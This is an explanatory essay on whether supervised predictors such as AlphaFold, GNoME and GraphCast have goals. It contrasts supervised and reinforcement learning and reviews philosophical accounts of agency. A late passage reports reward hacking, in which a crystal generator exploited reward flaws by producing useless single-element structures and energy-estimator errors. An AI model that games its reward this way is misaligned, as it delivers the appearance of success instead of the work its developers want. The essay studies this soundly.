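# Do supervised scientific predictors such as AlphaFold and GNoME have goals?

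## What are these models, and what would it mean for one to have a goal?

AlphaFold, GNoME and GraphCast are neural networks from Google DeepMind. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein, GNoME predicts the energy of a crystal, and GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours from now. Each is a predictor, meaning a model trained to output the correct answer for a given input. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights. Engineers usually don't change them afterwards, and a model whose weights are kept fixed is called "frozen".

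People often describe such models as if they were making an effort, saying for example that AlphaFold "tries" to find the right structure. Its developers use similar language. To see how a prediction takes shape, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, added a read-out to each of the network's 48 main processing blocks. A protein passes through the blocks four times, so this gave them 192 intermediate structures, each of which they call the "belief of the network". They report that for one hard protein, from the virus that causes Covid-19, the network "searches and rearranges" parts of the structure for many layers before settling on a structure.

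AlphaFold takes in a protein sequence, runs a fixed series of calculations, outputs a list of coordinates, and stops. It does not run an experiment or check whether the protein has that shape. This makes "tries" look like a figure of speech, but the calculations alone don't settle whether it is one. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, also consists of calculations, and many people would say that it aims to win.

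### What goes in and what comes out

AlphaFold 2, the 2021 version, takes a protein's amino-acid sequence, the aligned sequences of related proteins and, where they exist, a few known structures of relatives (templates). It outputs the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen, with a confidence estimate for each part. Jumper and colleagues trained it on experimental structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, up to April 2018. The main training score aligns the predicted structure with the experimental one in many ways and penalises the distance between each atom's predicted and true position. The team also used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, and treated those predictions as known answers when training the final model. Three in four examples in the final training mixture came from them.

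AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in May 2024, covers more kinds of molecule than AlphaFold 2 and predicts how proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs fit together. Unlike AlphaFold 2, it is a diffusion model. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, describe how they displaced the atoms of known structures at random during training and scored the network on recovering the true positions. To make a prediction, the program starts from noise and removes it step by step. Different noise can lead to a different structure, so AlphaFold 3 gives a range of answers rather than the single answer AlphaFold 2 gave.

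GNoME predicts only one number, a crystal's total energy, from the crystal's structure or just its chemical formula. The researchers compare that energy with those of competing compounds to judge whether the crystal would be stable or tend to break down into something else. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, trained the first models on about 69,000 materials and reached an average error of 21 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. After several rounds of adding new calculations to the training data, the final models reached 11. The energies treated as correct are themselves calculated using density functional theory, a standard approximation in quantum mechanics. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, point out that these calculations describe crystals at effectively absolute zero,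 and that GNoME covers only inorganic crystals, which are just one kind of material.

The weather models predict the state of the atmosphere from its recent states. GraphCast receives two snapshots of the global weather, six hours apart, and predicts the next, as 227 numbers at each of about a million grid points. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GraphCast*, 2022) trained it on the years 1979 to 2017 of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). To forecast ten days ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as input. GenCast does the same in twelve-hour steps, but it is a diffusion model like AlphaFold 3 and can produce many different forecasts from one starting point. Forecasters use the spread among them to judge how uncertain the weather is.

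The two diffusion models generate samples, but they are still predictors because they are trained against recorded outcomes. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) used forty years of recorded weather, and at every training step the record contained the state that actually came next. The noise changes how the model arrives at an answer and how many answers it can give, but the record still determines what counts as correct.

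ECMWF has run its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), operationally since February 2025 (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). Like GraphCast, it uses two recent states to produce a forecast six hours ahead. Version 2 went live on 12 May 2026 in single-forecast and ensemble forms. The ensemble produces 51 separate fifteen-day forecasts four times a day (ECMWF, *AIFS ENS v2*). With the same upgrade, ECMWF stopped running GraphCast and other outside models, so GraphCast now matters mainly as the design that later models took up. Google's current model is WeatherNext 3, from September 2026. Its developers trained it partly on weather-station readings and satellite estimates of rainfall, because a model that learns only from reconstructions such as ERA5 inherits their biases (*WeatherNext 3*).

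### Answers and rewards

These systems are too big to follow by hand, so this section uses a toy example, a rain forecaster for a single town. Each evening it receives a few measurements and predicts tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres. The next day someone reads the rain gauge, and the forecaster's score depends on how close its prediction was to the reading.

Suppose the model has a single weight, *w*, and a single input, humidity on a scale from 0 to 1. Its forecast is *w* times the humidity. With *w* at 5 and humidity at 0.8, it forecasts 4 mm of rain, but the gauge shows 2 mm. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures the error. A common choice is the square of the difference, here 2² = 4. The training program calculates which way to move *w* to reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × (4 − 2) × 0.8 = 3.2, so the program lowers *w* by a small fraction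 of 3.2, say a tenth. The new weight is 4.68, which would change the forecast for the same evening to about 3.7 mm and the loss to about 3.0. Repeating this over thousands of evenings improves the forecasts. The large models learn by the same procedure, with millions of weights or more.

This is supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with supplied correct outputs by reducing its error on each. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, identifies two features of it. The feedback specifies what the output should have been, in this case 2 mm. The forecaster's outputs also don't affect the inputs it receives next, since tomorrow's humidity will be the same whatever it forecasts tonight.

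Reinforcement learning lacks both features. It trains a system on rewards that follow the system's own actions, and those actions also shape its later situation. For example, an irrigation controller for the town might set how far the valve of a water tank opens each morning. Nobody knows the correct setting for 3 June, so training uses a reward, a number that grades the result of each action, perhaps according to how green the crops look that evening. Water used today is also missing from the tank tomorrow. Training therefore adjusts the controller towards a high total reward over the whole season, and a good controller may let the crops wilt a little in June to save water for August.

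The valve is an example of an action channel, a route by which a model's outputs change the world or the model's own later inputs. A rain forecaster has no such route if nobody reads its forecasts. Most real predictors do have one, because people read their outputs and act on them. GraphCast also has a limited action channel inside the computer, since each of its outputs becomes its next input. Lam and colleagues trained it by scoring runs of up to twelve steps together, so an early output mattered partly through its effect on later ones. Price and colleagues trained GenCast on single steps only. In both cases, the historical weather record supplied the correct answer for every step, and the model's outputs could not change that record.

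### Three claims about one forecaster

These terms let us separate three claims that people often make together about the rain forecaster: that it is for predicting rain, that its training minimised its error, and that it aims to be accurate.

To say the forecaster is *for* predicting rain is to say it has a function, which is what a thing was designed or selected to do. Many things have functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood, and it fails at that function when it pumps badly, but as Butlin notes, this does not make the heart an agent. The forecaster's function comes from the people who built it and the town that uses it, and it would keep that function even if it predicted rain very badly.

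The claim about error concerns the training procedure, so anyone with the code can check it. The loss may not measure how well the forecaster serves its purpose. Suppose that, based on past weather, there is a 30 per cent chance of 10 mm of rain and a 70 per cent chance of none. A forecast of 0 mm has an expected squared error of 30, and a forecast of 10 mm has one of 70. The average, 3 mm, has the lowest expected squared error, 21. Training therefore pushes the forecaster towards 3 mm, even though either 10 mm or nothing will fall. Someone deciding whether to hold a wedding outdoors would find the 30 per cent chance of rain more useful to know.

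The large models show similar gaps. An earlier version of AIFS, which Moldovan and colleagues trained on squared error, sometimes forecast negative rainfall. That is physically impossible, but on a dry day a slightly negative forecast adds almost nothing to the squared error. The team fixed this by adding a final layer that turns negative values into zero. Their loss also multiplies errors in surface pressure by 10 and errors in total rainfall by 0.025. They chose such factors by experiment, largely to balance the variables during training, so the factors tell us little about what people want from a weather forecast.

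That leaves the claim that the forecaster aims at accuracy. A system has a goal if it produces its outputs in order to bring about some outcome. To decide whether a system does this, Daniel Dennett asks whether treating it as a goal-seeker helps to predict what it does, while Butlin asks what kind of learning produced it. On either account the claim is about the forecaster itself, so neither the engineers' purpose in building it nor the arithmetic that adjusted its weights is enough to establish the claim. In the toy example, a program separate from the forecaster calculated the loss, and that program no longer runs once the weights are frozen.

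It may also be unclear which goal a predictor has. For the forecaster, "accuracy" could mean matching the gauge tomorrow or keeping the total error low over the year. One could even propose that the forecaster aims to keep the townspeople dry. On ordinary days, the same forecasts fit all three goals. Similarly, for AlphaFold 2, "the right structure" might mean the shape the protein takes in a living cell or the shape an experimenter would record. Jumper and colleagues describe its training in terms of the recorded shape, saying that it learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank.

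The difference could show if the forecaster had an action channel. Suppose a cloud-seeding company reads the town's forecast and flies whenever it exceeds 5 mm, and its flights reliably bring exactly 6 mm. On the doubtful evening above, a forecast of 3 mm still has an expected squared error of 21. A forecast of 6 mm would cause 6 mm of rain, so its error would be zero. If the forecaster had low error as its goal and could work out what the company would do, we would expect it to output 6. If it simply returns the average rainfall that followed similar evenings in its training data, it will output 3. Outputting 6 because the flights would make that forecast correct would be good evidence of a goal, but an output of 3 might only mean that the forecaster had no information about the company.

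Saying that a system has motivation is an even stronger claim, because it means that an internal state moves the system towards its goal. The rain forecaster has a single weight, which turns humidity into millimetres of rain, so it has no room for a separate state that drives its outputs towards low error. AlphaFold and GraphCast have millions of weights, so their size doesn't settle whether they have such a state, and a claim about their motivation needs evidence about what those weights do.

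## How does training a predictor differ from training a game player?

If a model has a goal, the goal most likely came from its training. Predictors and game players both start with useless outputs and improve through many small adjustments, but the adjustments are based on different information. That information determines whether training can favour an output because of what it leads to later.

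### One supervised update

The rain forecaster ended its first evening of training with a weight of 4.68. Suppose the humidity on the second evening is 0.5, so that it predicts 2.34 mm, and the gauge then shows 3 mm. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (2.34 − 3) × 0.5 = −0.66, so this time the training program raises the weight, to about 4.75. The general rule is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

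The learning rate, here a tenth, sets the size of the step.

The first evening's forecast affects this calculation only through the small change it made to the weight. The textbook definition that Butlin quotes reflects this by describing the training examples as a set of input-output pairs, which has no order and no record of what happened after the model gave an output.

The large predictors are trained by the same rule but have more weights. *Aligning Protein Conformation Ensemble Generation with Physical Feedback* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard loss for diffusion models as a weighted average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². Here x_t is a known structure to which the training program has added noise ε, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of that noise. Because the program added the noise, it can compare the estimate with the exact answer. AlphaFold 3's version scores atom positions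 instead of noise. A diffusion model makes a prediction in steps, each starting from the result of the one before. In this kind of training, each step instead starts from a noisy copy of a known structure, so a poor output doesn't make the next step harder.

### One reinforcement-learning update

Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, uses estimates in place of the missing correct answers. For each state *s* and action *a*, the irrigation controller stores a number Q(*s*, *a*), its estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes that action. After each action, the training program calculates the temporal-difference error:

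R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Like the forecaster's gauge reading, the first two terms together give a better-informed value, in this case for the action just taken. But only R comes from outside, because the second term uses one of the controller's own estimates, which may be badly wrong early in training.

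A season of just two mornings, one in June and one in August, shows how the rule works. The tank holds enough water for only one of them. Opening the valve in June earns a reward of 2 and leaves nothing for August. Keeping it shut in June earns 0, but opening it in the August heat then earns 10. In this example, γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and each update moves an estimate halfway towards its new value. The last three columns of the table give the estimates at the end of each year.

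| Year | June action | Temporal-difference error in June | Open in June | Keep shut in June | Open in August with a full tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Keep shut | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | Keep shut | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 4 | Keep shut | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

After the first year, the estimate for opening the valve in June is 1, and the estimate for keeping it shut is 0. The controller keeps it shut in the second year only because such programs make some choices at random, to try out actions with low estimates. Keeping it shut earns nothing in June, and its estimate stays at 0. In August, however, the reward of 10 raises the estimate for opening the valve with a full tank from 0 to 5. When the controller keeps the valve shut again in the third June, the reward is still 0, but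 the resulting state now has a value of 5. The estimate for keeping the valve shut therefore rises to 2.25, which is higher than the estimate for opening it. It continues to rise towards 9, while the estimate for opening the valve in June can never exceed 2.

So the controller learns to choose an action for the state it leads to, even though the action itself earns nothing. This is instrumental behaviour, and training produced it without anyone labelling the June choice as correct. The supervised rule has no term that could produce this behaviour, because it compares each output only with the answer for that output.

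Rewards alone don't have this effect either. With γ at 0, the error becomes R − Q(s, a), and the controller would settle on opening the valve every June because that earns a reward of 2 instead of 0. Butlin makes a similar point about "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, in which a program learns which of several levers pays best. Pulling a lever never changes the machine, so looking beyond the next payout wouldn't help the program earn more.

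The trained controller may also do less planning than its behaviour suggests. With its estimates frozen, it looks up two numbers in June and picks the action with the larger one, without working out that August will be hot. Butlin gives R-Max as an example of a method that does calculate ahead. It keeps a table of which state tends to follow each action and adds up the rewards along possible sequences before choosing. A frozen Q-learning controller and an R-Max controller could set the valve identically every morning, so someone watching only the valve couldn't tell which one calculates ahead.

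### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and a value *v* between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end.

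Before each move, the program simulates many continuations from the current position. It favours moves with a high probability and a high value that it has not yet tried often. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a second set of probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than the network's original probabilities because it reflects what came later in the simulations. The program picks its move using **π** and plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

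Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Suppose the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move went on to win. The first term is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the update raises the value for that position. Suppose the network also gave one move a probability of 0.3, while the search spent 60 per cent of its simulations on it. The second term pushes the 0.3 towards 0.6. The last term keeps the weights small.

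Each of these updates is the same kind of step as the rain forecaster's. An engineer with a saved file of positions, search results and final scores could run the update without knowing that the file came from self-play. AlphaZero's training differs from AlphaFold's in where the targets come from. Changing AlphaFold's weights had no effect on the experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank. AlphaZero's weights determine how it plays, so each change in the weights alters the next games and therefore the positions, search results and scores that the network learns from.

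AlphaFold 2 complicates this contrast a little, because many of its training targets were predictions by an earlier version of the network. But nobody compared those predictions with an experiment before reusing them, whereas the rules of chess determine the result of every game that AlphaZero plays. AlphaFold's predictions also had no effect on which protein it trained on next.

Silver and colleagues started AlphaZero from random play and gave it only the rules. They ran 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, then a champion chess program, and the finished version lost none of its 100 games against it. Supervised training on Stockfish's moves would have given AlphaZero no direct way to learn that some of those moves were mistakes.

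The scoring also shapes the style of play. In Go, players count territory in points, but AlphaZero receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. Suppose a cautious move wins by half a point 90 per cent of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, while a bold move wins by thirty points 70 per cent of the time and otherwise loses by thirty. The cautious move has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the bold one 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so training favours caution. If the score were the margin in points, the expected scores would be 0.4 and 12, and training would favour boldness. Silver and colleagues report only wins, draws and losses, so their results don't show how often AlphaZero gave up a larger margin for a safer win.

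Draws show the same dependence. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, learned to maximise the probability of winning, which works when every game ends in a win or a loss. In chess, that rule would favour a move that wins 40 per cent of the time and loses 60 per cent over one that secures a draw. AlphaZero learned to maximise the expected result, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The first move has an expected result of −0.2 and the draw has 0, so AlphaZero's training favours the draw.

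A predictor's outputs follow the details of its scoring, as the rain forecaster's compromise of 3 mm did. The cautious player's moves do too, though it is natural to describe that player as wanting to win. AlphaZero's training differs in that the scored event, the end of the game, comes later and depends on the moves.

### Separating the training from the acting

AlphaFold learned from supplied answers and takes no actions, while AlphaZero learned from rewards and makes moves that change the board. If AlphaZero seems to have a goal and AlphaFold doesn't, comparing them can't show which of these two differences is responsible.

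Some systems combine features of both. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a chess player entirely on supplied answers. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ProteinZero*, used rewards to tune a model that only designs proteins. In the table, an output counts as an action if it changes a situation outside the program that the program then has to deal with.

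| | Outputs are not actions | Outputs are actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned from supplied answers** | AlphaFold | The chess transformer |
| **Learned from rewards** | ProteinZero | AlphaZero |

### A chess player that learned from answers

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and extracted about 530 million positions. They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single computer about 8,864 days. They then shuffled the positions and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. Their largest model has 270 million weights.

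The program uses the network to make a prediction for every legal move, then plays the move with the highest expected chance of winning, without simulating continuations. On Lichess it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that supplied the answers. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why its rating was lower against programs than against humans. Humans often resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may exploit the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

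Memorised positions can't explain this strength. The largest transformer solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions were in its training data. AlphaZero solved 95.6 per cent with search. Without search, AlphaZero's networks, which are about a tenth of the transformer's size, solved at most 82.0 per cent. The network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that also learned from self-play, solved 95.9 per cent without search. Either kind of training can therefore produce strong play without search, so playing strength is a poor guide to which kind a program had.

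The transformer was trained on Stockfish's evaluations, which give every forced win a value of 100 per cent, so a move that leads to checkmate in three gets the same value as one that leads to checkmate in five. Ruoss and colleagues found that the program sometimes switched between winning plans in such positions and drew or even lost the game. To limit this, when the program's five best moves all score above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation confirms this, the program plays whichever of them Stockfish ranks highest. The player on Lichess therefore had help from a program that does search when its position was completely won.

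AlphaZero's scoring also treats a quick win and a slow one alike, so that tie alone doesn't show that the wandering transformer has no goal of winning. The two programs differ in how training responds to a wasted win. If AlphaZero wanders into a draw during training, that game scores 0, and the next updates lower the value of the positions where it wandered. The transformer's training target for the same position stays at 100 per cent, because Stockfish's estimate doesn't depend on how well the transformer plays afterwards, so its training couldn't correct a habit that shows up only over several moves.

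It is also unclear which part of this program would have a goal. The network only predicts winning chances. A separate line of code picks the move with the highest chance, and if someone changed that line to pick the lowest, the same unchanged network would help the program lose. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that predicts Stockfish's preferred move directly. In a comparison of small models, it solved 65.7 per cent of puzzles, against 83.3 per cent for the version that predicts the value of each move. So a program can play passable chess by copying choices, without estimating its chances of winning.

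The chess transformer's moves set up later wins, but it learned this from Stockfish's answers, and accounts of goals differ on whether sensitivity to consequences copied from another system counts as having a goal (Butlin holds that it doesn't). Its moves also don't show whether the network works through future positions internally or recognises good moves by their general features.

### Scientific models that learned from rewards

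ProteinZero roughly reverses AlphaFold's task. It takes the shape of a protein's backbone and proposes an amino-acid sequence that should fold into it. Wang and colleagues started from InstructPLM, a model with about 6.6 billion weights that had been trained on known pairs of structures and sequences. They froze those weights and trained a small set of added ones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the total.

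For each backbone, the model proposes several sequences. ESMFold, a structure predictor similar to AlphaFold but faster, predicts the shape of each one, and the training program measures how well that shape matches the target. A second score estimates the protein's stability. The program combines the two into a reward and compares each sequence with the others for the same backbone:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

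If four sequences earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first sequence more likely and the last less likely, without treating any of the four as the correct answer. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and another term discourages nearly identical sequences.

On short proteins, the share of backbones with successful designs rose from 84.45 to 90.13 per cent. A design counted as successful if its predicted shape was close to the target and the protein was stable according to another program, FoldX. When AlphaFold 3 predicted the shapes instead of ESMFold, success still rose, from 86.98 to 91.56 per cent, so the improvement didn't come only from exploiting ESMFold's errors. These are all computer tests, and Wang and colleagues say that only experiments could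 confirm that the designs work. Without the term for variety, success was slightly higher, at 90.23 per cent, but the measure of diversity fell from 0.306 to 0.268. *From Supervision to Exploration* (2025), which compares several protein models and reinforcement-learning methods, also reports that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding high-reward designs but reduced the variety of those designs.

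ProteinZero writes each protein sequence one amino acid at a time, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. Training assigns every choice in a sequence the advantage calculated for the finished sequence, so an early amino acid can become more likely because of what it allows later in the same protein. From one protein to the next, the task resembles a bandit problem, in which choices earn rewards but don't affect later situations, because ProteinZero's outputs don't affect which backbone it receives next.

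*Fine-tuning Pocket-Aware Diffusion Models via Denoising Policy Optimization* (2026) treats each noise-removing step a diffusion model takes to design a drug-like molecule as an action, and the whole run as a sequence of decisions that earns a reward. In this technical sense the model acts, but its actions, like GraphCast's, change only data inside the computer while it designs the molecule.

Rewards can strongly change such a model. Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, tuned a crystal generator by treating its choice of chemical element for each atom as an action and rewarding structures that were stable or nearly so, distinct from one another, and absent from the training database. The share of outputs that met a standard benchmark's version of these criteria rose from 13.4 to 45.5 per cent. When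 they tuned the rest of the generator but left the element choices alone, the share fell to 9.8 per cent. The tuned generator also produced more invalid structures, as the share passing the benchmark's basic checks fell from 94.1 to 69.8 per cent.

Earlier versions of the reward had flaws. In one run, the generator produced new arrangements of single elements, such as magnesium atoms in an unusual packing. These counted as stable, distinct and new, and made up 53.5 per cent of that run's apparent successes, but they were useless as new materials. In another run, the generator increasingly produced compositions for which the program that estimates energies gives unrealistically low values. Prakash and colleagues added a rule to the reward after each problem.

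Reinforcement-learning researchers call this reward hacking, but it doesn't require a scheming model. The generator doesn't receive the reward as an input. The training program scored the finished crystals and made high-scoring choices more likely, so once a few magnesium packings had appeared by chance and scored well, more would follow, whether or not the generator represented the reward. The results show that reward training can push a model hard towards an unintended outcome, but not whether the tuned model has that outcome as a goal.

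Structure predictors have also been trained with rewards. DiffDock-Pocket predicts how a small molecule sits in a protein, but it often gives physically impossible answers, such as ones with atoms too close together. *Teaching diffusion models physics* describes tuning it with a reward for physical validity, given at the end of each prediction. The share of cases in which its top-ranked answer was both accurate and physically valid rose from 46.2 to 58.8 per cent. In use, the tuned model still takes in a protein and a molecule, predicts a position, and stops. Anyone who thinks that reward training gives a model a goal therefore has to explain what this one gained besides better predictions.

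The label "reinforcement learning" is also used loosely. Pei, Song and colleagues, in *Enhancing AlphaFold3 for Protein-Ligand Co-Folding via Reinforcement Learning*, use it for a method that tunes models like AlphaFold 3 on examples marked as good or bad. Lu and colleagues tuned a similar model with energies from a physics program, so that it would give a protein's low-energy shapes a higher probability. The shapes came from a dataset of simulations, so the model's own outputs did not determine what it learned from. They also show that their method becomes direct preference optimisation when it compares two shapes at a time and uses only the order of their energies. Direct preference optimisation turns the aim of maximising a reward into supervised learning on pairs, each with a better and a worse example.

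Wang and colleagues also tested a version of ProteinZero in which the model proposes sequences, the program keeps those with the highest rewards, and training then treats them as correct answers. Each update is supervised, but the answers come from the model's own outputs and are selected by a score, as in AlphaZero's training. This version had a success rate of 89.29 per cent on short proteins, compared with 90.13 per cent for the main version. The name of a training method is therefore not enough to tell whether a tuned model could have learned instrumental behaviour. One has to check whether, during training, the model's earlier outputs affected its later inputs and received credit for the later results.

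## On which philosophical accounts does a predictor have a goal?

AlphaFold's training did not reward it for anything its outputs led to. Whether that rules out a goal depends on what a goal is, which philosophers disagree about. Some look at how a system came to behave as it does, while others look only at how it behaves now. The American philosopher Fred Dretske developed an influential account of the first kind in the 1980s and 1990s, and AlphaFold seems to be an agent on that account.

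### Dretske's conditions

For Dretske, an action is behaviour that thought governs. The thought can be very simple, as long as what it is about helps to explain the behaviour. As Butlin summarises the account, an output is an action if it comes about in the following way:

- An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of the world.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
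- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Seeing a red pellet puts the bird's visual system into a certain state. The bird pecks at a few pellets, likes the taste, and comes to peck whenever that state occurs. It would not have learned to do this if the state were unrelated to red pellets, because pecking in response to the state would not have led to the taste it liked. Dretske therefore treats the state as a simple belief that there are red pellets ahead.

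The learning requirement excludes simpler things such as thermostats. A thermostat's internal state correlates with low temperature and turns on the heating, but an engineer set up that connection. Dennett objected that Dretske gave no clear reason why the connection must come from learning and not from evolution or design. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) raises a similar doubt, suggesting that engineers could preload a machine with states that will later come to represent things. This dispute doesn't affect AlphaFold's case, because AlphaFold did learn.

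Butlin tests Dretske's conditions on AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. After training, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the network to give "panda" a high probability. Training preserved the weights that make the pattern produce this output because the pattern correlates with pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all the conditions.

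The same argument applies to AlphaFold. Jumper and colleagues recovered rough structures from the network's intermediate blocks, so its internal states correlate with the shapes of proteins. Suppose one such state correlates with contact between two distant parts of the chain. That state causes the network to place those parts close together, and training strengthened this link because the parts touch in the recorded structures. So either AlphaFold acts every time it outputs a structure, or Dretske's conditions are too weak.

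Dretske himself would have rejected the idea that AlphaFold acts. In 1993 he wrote that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because intelligence has to be a product of learning and artificial things are not products of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had earlier discussed artificial networks that learn.

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) describes AI systems as agents because people design them to pursue specific goals, such as classifying images or driving cars. By that standard, AlphaFold has the goal of predicting protein structures. But unless "pursue" means more than "serve", the same standard implies that everything with a function has a goal, including a corkscrew.

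### Functions without goals

Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak, because AlexNet performs a function without pursuing a goal. To explain the difference, Butlin starts from the selected-effects theory, a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology. It holds that the function of a body part is whatever effect led natural selection to preserve earlier parts of that kind. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is their function. The function also sets the standard of success, so a quiet heart that pumps well is not malfunctioning.

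Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Butlin extends this theory to learning. Training keeps combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that don't, so the surviving weights have the function of producing those effects. On this view, AlphaFold's weights have the function of turning sequences into accurate structures, and a wrong structure is a failure. But some things persist because of their effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Shea therefore accepts only certain processes as sources of functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback.

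Butlin then says what a goal needs in addition. On this "instrumental view", an entity is an agent if and only if:

- through a process that involves learning, it has come to give some outputs only when it receives certain inputs; and
- that process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about how outputs change later inputs, and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

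Butlin intends "being an agent" and "having a goal" to cover exactly the same systems. The irrigation controller has a goal, since it learned to save water in June because of the effect on August. AlexNet has a function but no goal, because the labels it produced never affected which picture came next, and its learning method would have ignored any such effect. AlphaFold also has a function but no goal, for the same two reasons.

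Butlin separates goals from functions by sensitivity to later inputs because functions can belong to parts, such as a heart or a set of weights, while goals belong to whole systems. Only the whole controller deals with the tank and the crops over a season, and explaining why it shuts the valve in June requires mentioning the reward that the whole controller tends to get later. Each of AlphaFold's outputs is right or wrong by itself, so there is no sequence of steps towards a later result for a goal to explain.

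Okasha (2022) notes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that we can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, because antlers aren't an activity. Predicting is an activity, so AlphaFold is at least the kind of thing that could have a goal. An activity's function and goal often coincide, as when a bird dances to attract mates, but they can differ. Some plankton move up and down during the day to keep the light around them fairly constant, but the evolutionary benefit probably comes from something that varies with light, such as the risk from predators. Experiments with artificial lamps can show that the plankton are following the light.

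Okasha describes a general test for goal-directedness that the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed. A goal-directed system can reach its goal from many starting points and by different routes, and it adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. The human body, for example, keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent.

Nagel's test gives little support to the claim that AlphaFold aims at accuracy. A run of AlphaFold 3 looks a little like goal-directed behaviour as Nagel describes it. It can reach similar structures from different starting noise, and if someone added a little extra noise halfway through, the later steps would probably remove it. But a marble released anywhere in a bowl also ends up at the bottom, and Nagel added a further condition to exclude such cases. AlphaFold 3 also settles on a structure that its weights make likely, whether or not that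 structure is correct, and nothing in the run checks it against the real protein and corrects it.

### The copy and the swampman

Because Butlin's account depends on history, two systems that behave identically can differ in whether they have a goal. Suppose someone records the trained irrigation controller's choices, shut in June and open in August, and uses supervised learning to train a second controller on them. Both save water for August, but Butlin holds that only the original is an agent. The copy's outputs have instrumental value, and that value explains why they were in the training data, but the copy's training did not use it. For the same reason, the chess transformer has no goal on Butlin's account.

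Butlin can't rely on the original's ability to keep learning from results to distinguish it from the copy, because on the instrumental view a frozen system is still an agent if its outputs come from the right kind of learning. If the summers became cooler, the original could find a better schedule by itself, while the copy would need new examples. But if both controllers were frozen, they would behave the same way in any future weather.

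Butlin argues that an account that looks only at what happens inside a system at the moment of output would struggle to distinguish DQN, a program that learned Atari games from their scores, from the image classifier AlexNet, because DQN does about as little reasoning before each output as AlexNet does. But the two can be told apart without using their history, because DQN's moves lead towards a high score over a game and AlexNet's labels don't lead to anything. This criterion also counts the copied controller as having a goal. The comparison with AlexNet therefore doesn't establish that history matters.

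A more famous objection concerns the "swampman", an exact replica of a living adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. It would walk to a tap when thirsty, but it has never learned anything. Butlin accepts that it would not be an agent at first, which many people will find hard to believe. It is equally hard to believe that if a random-number generator happened to produce AlphaZero's weights, the resulting program would beat Stockfish without having the goal of winning, as his account implies.

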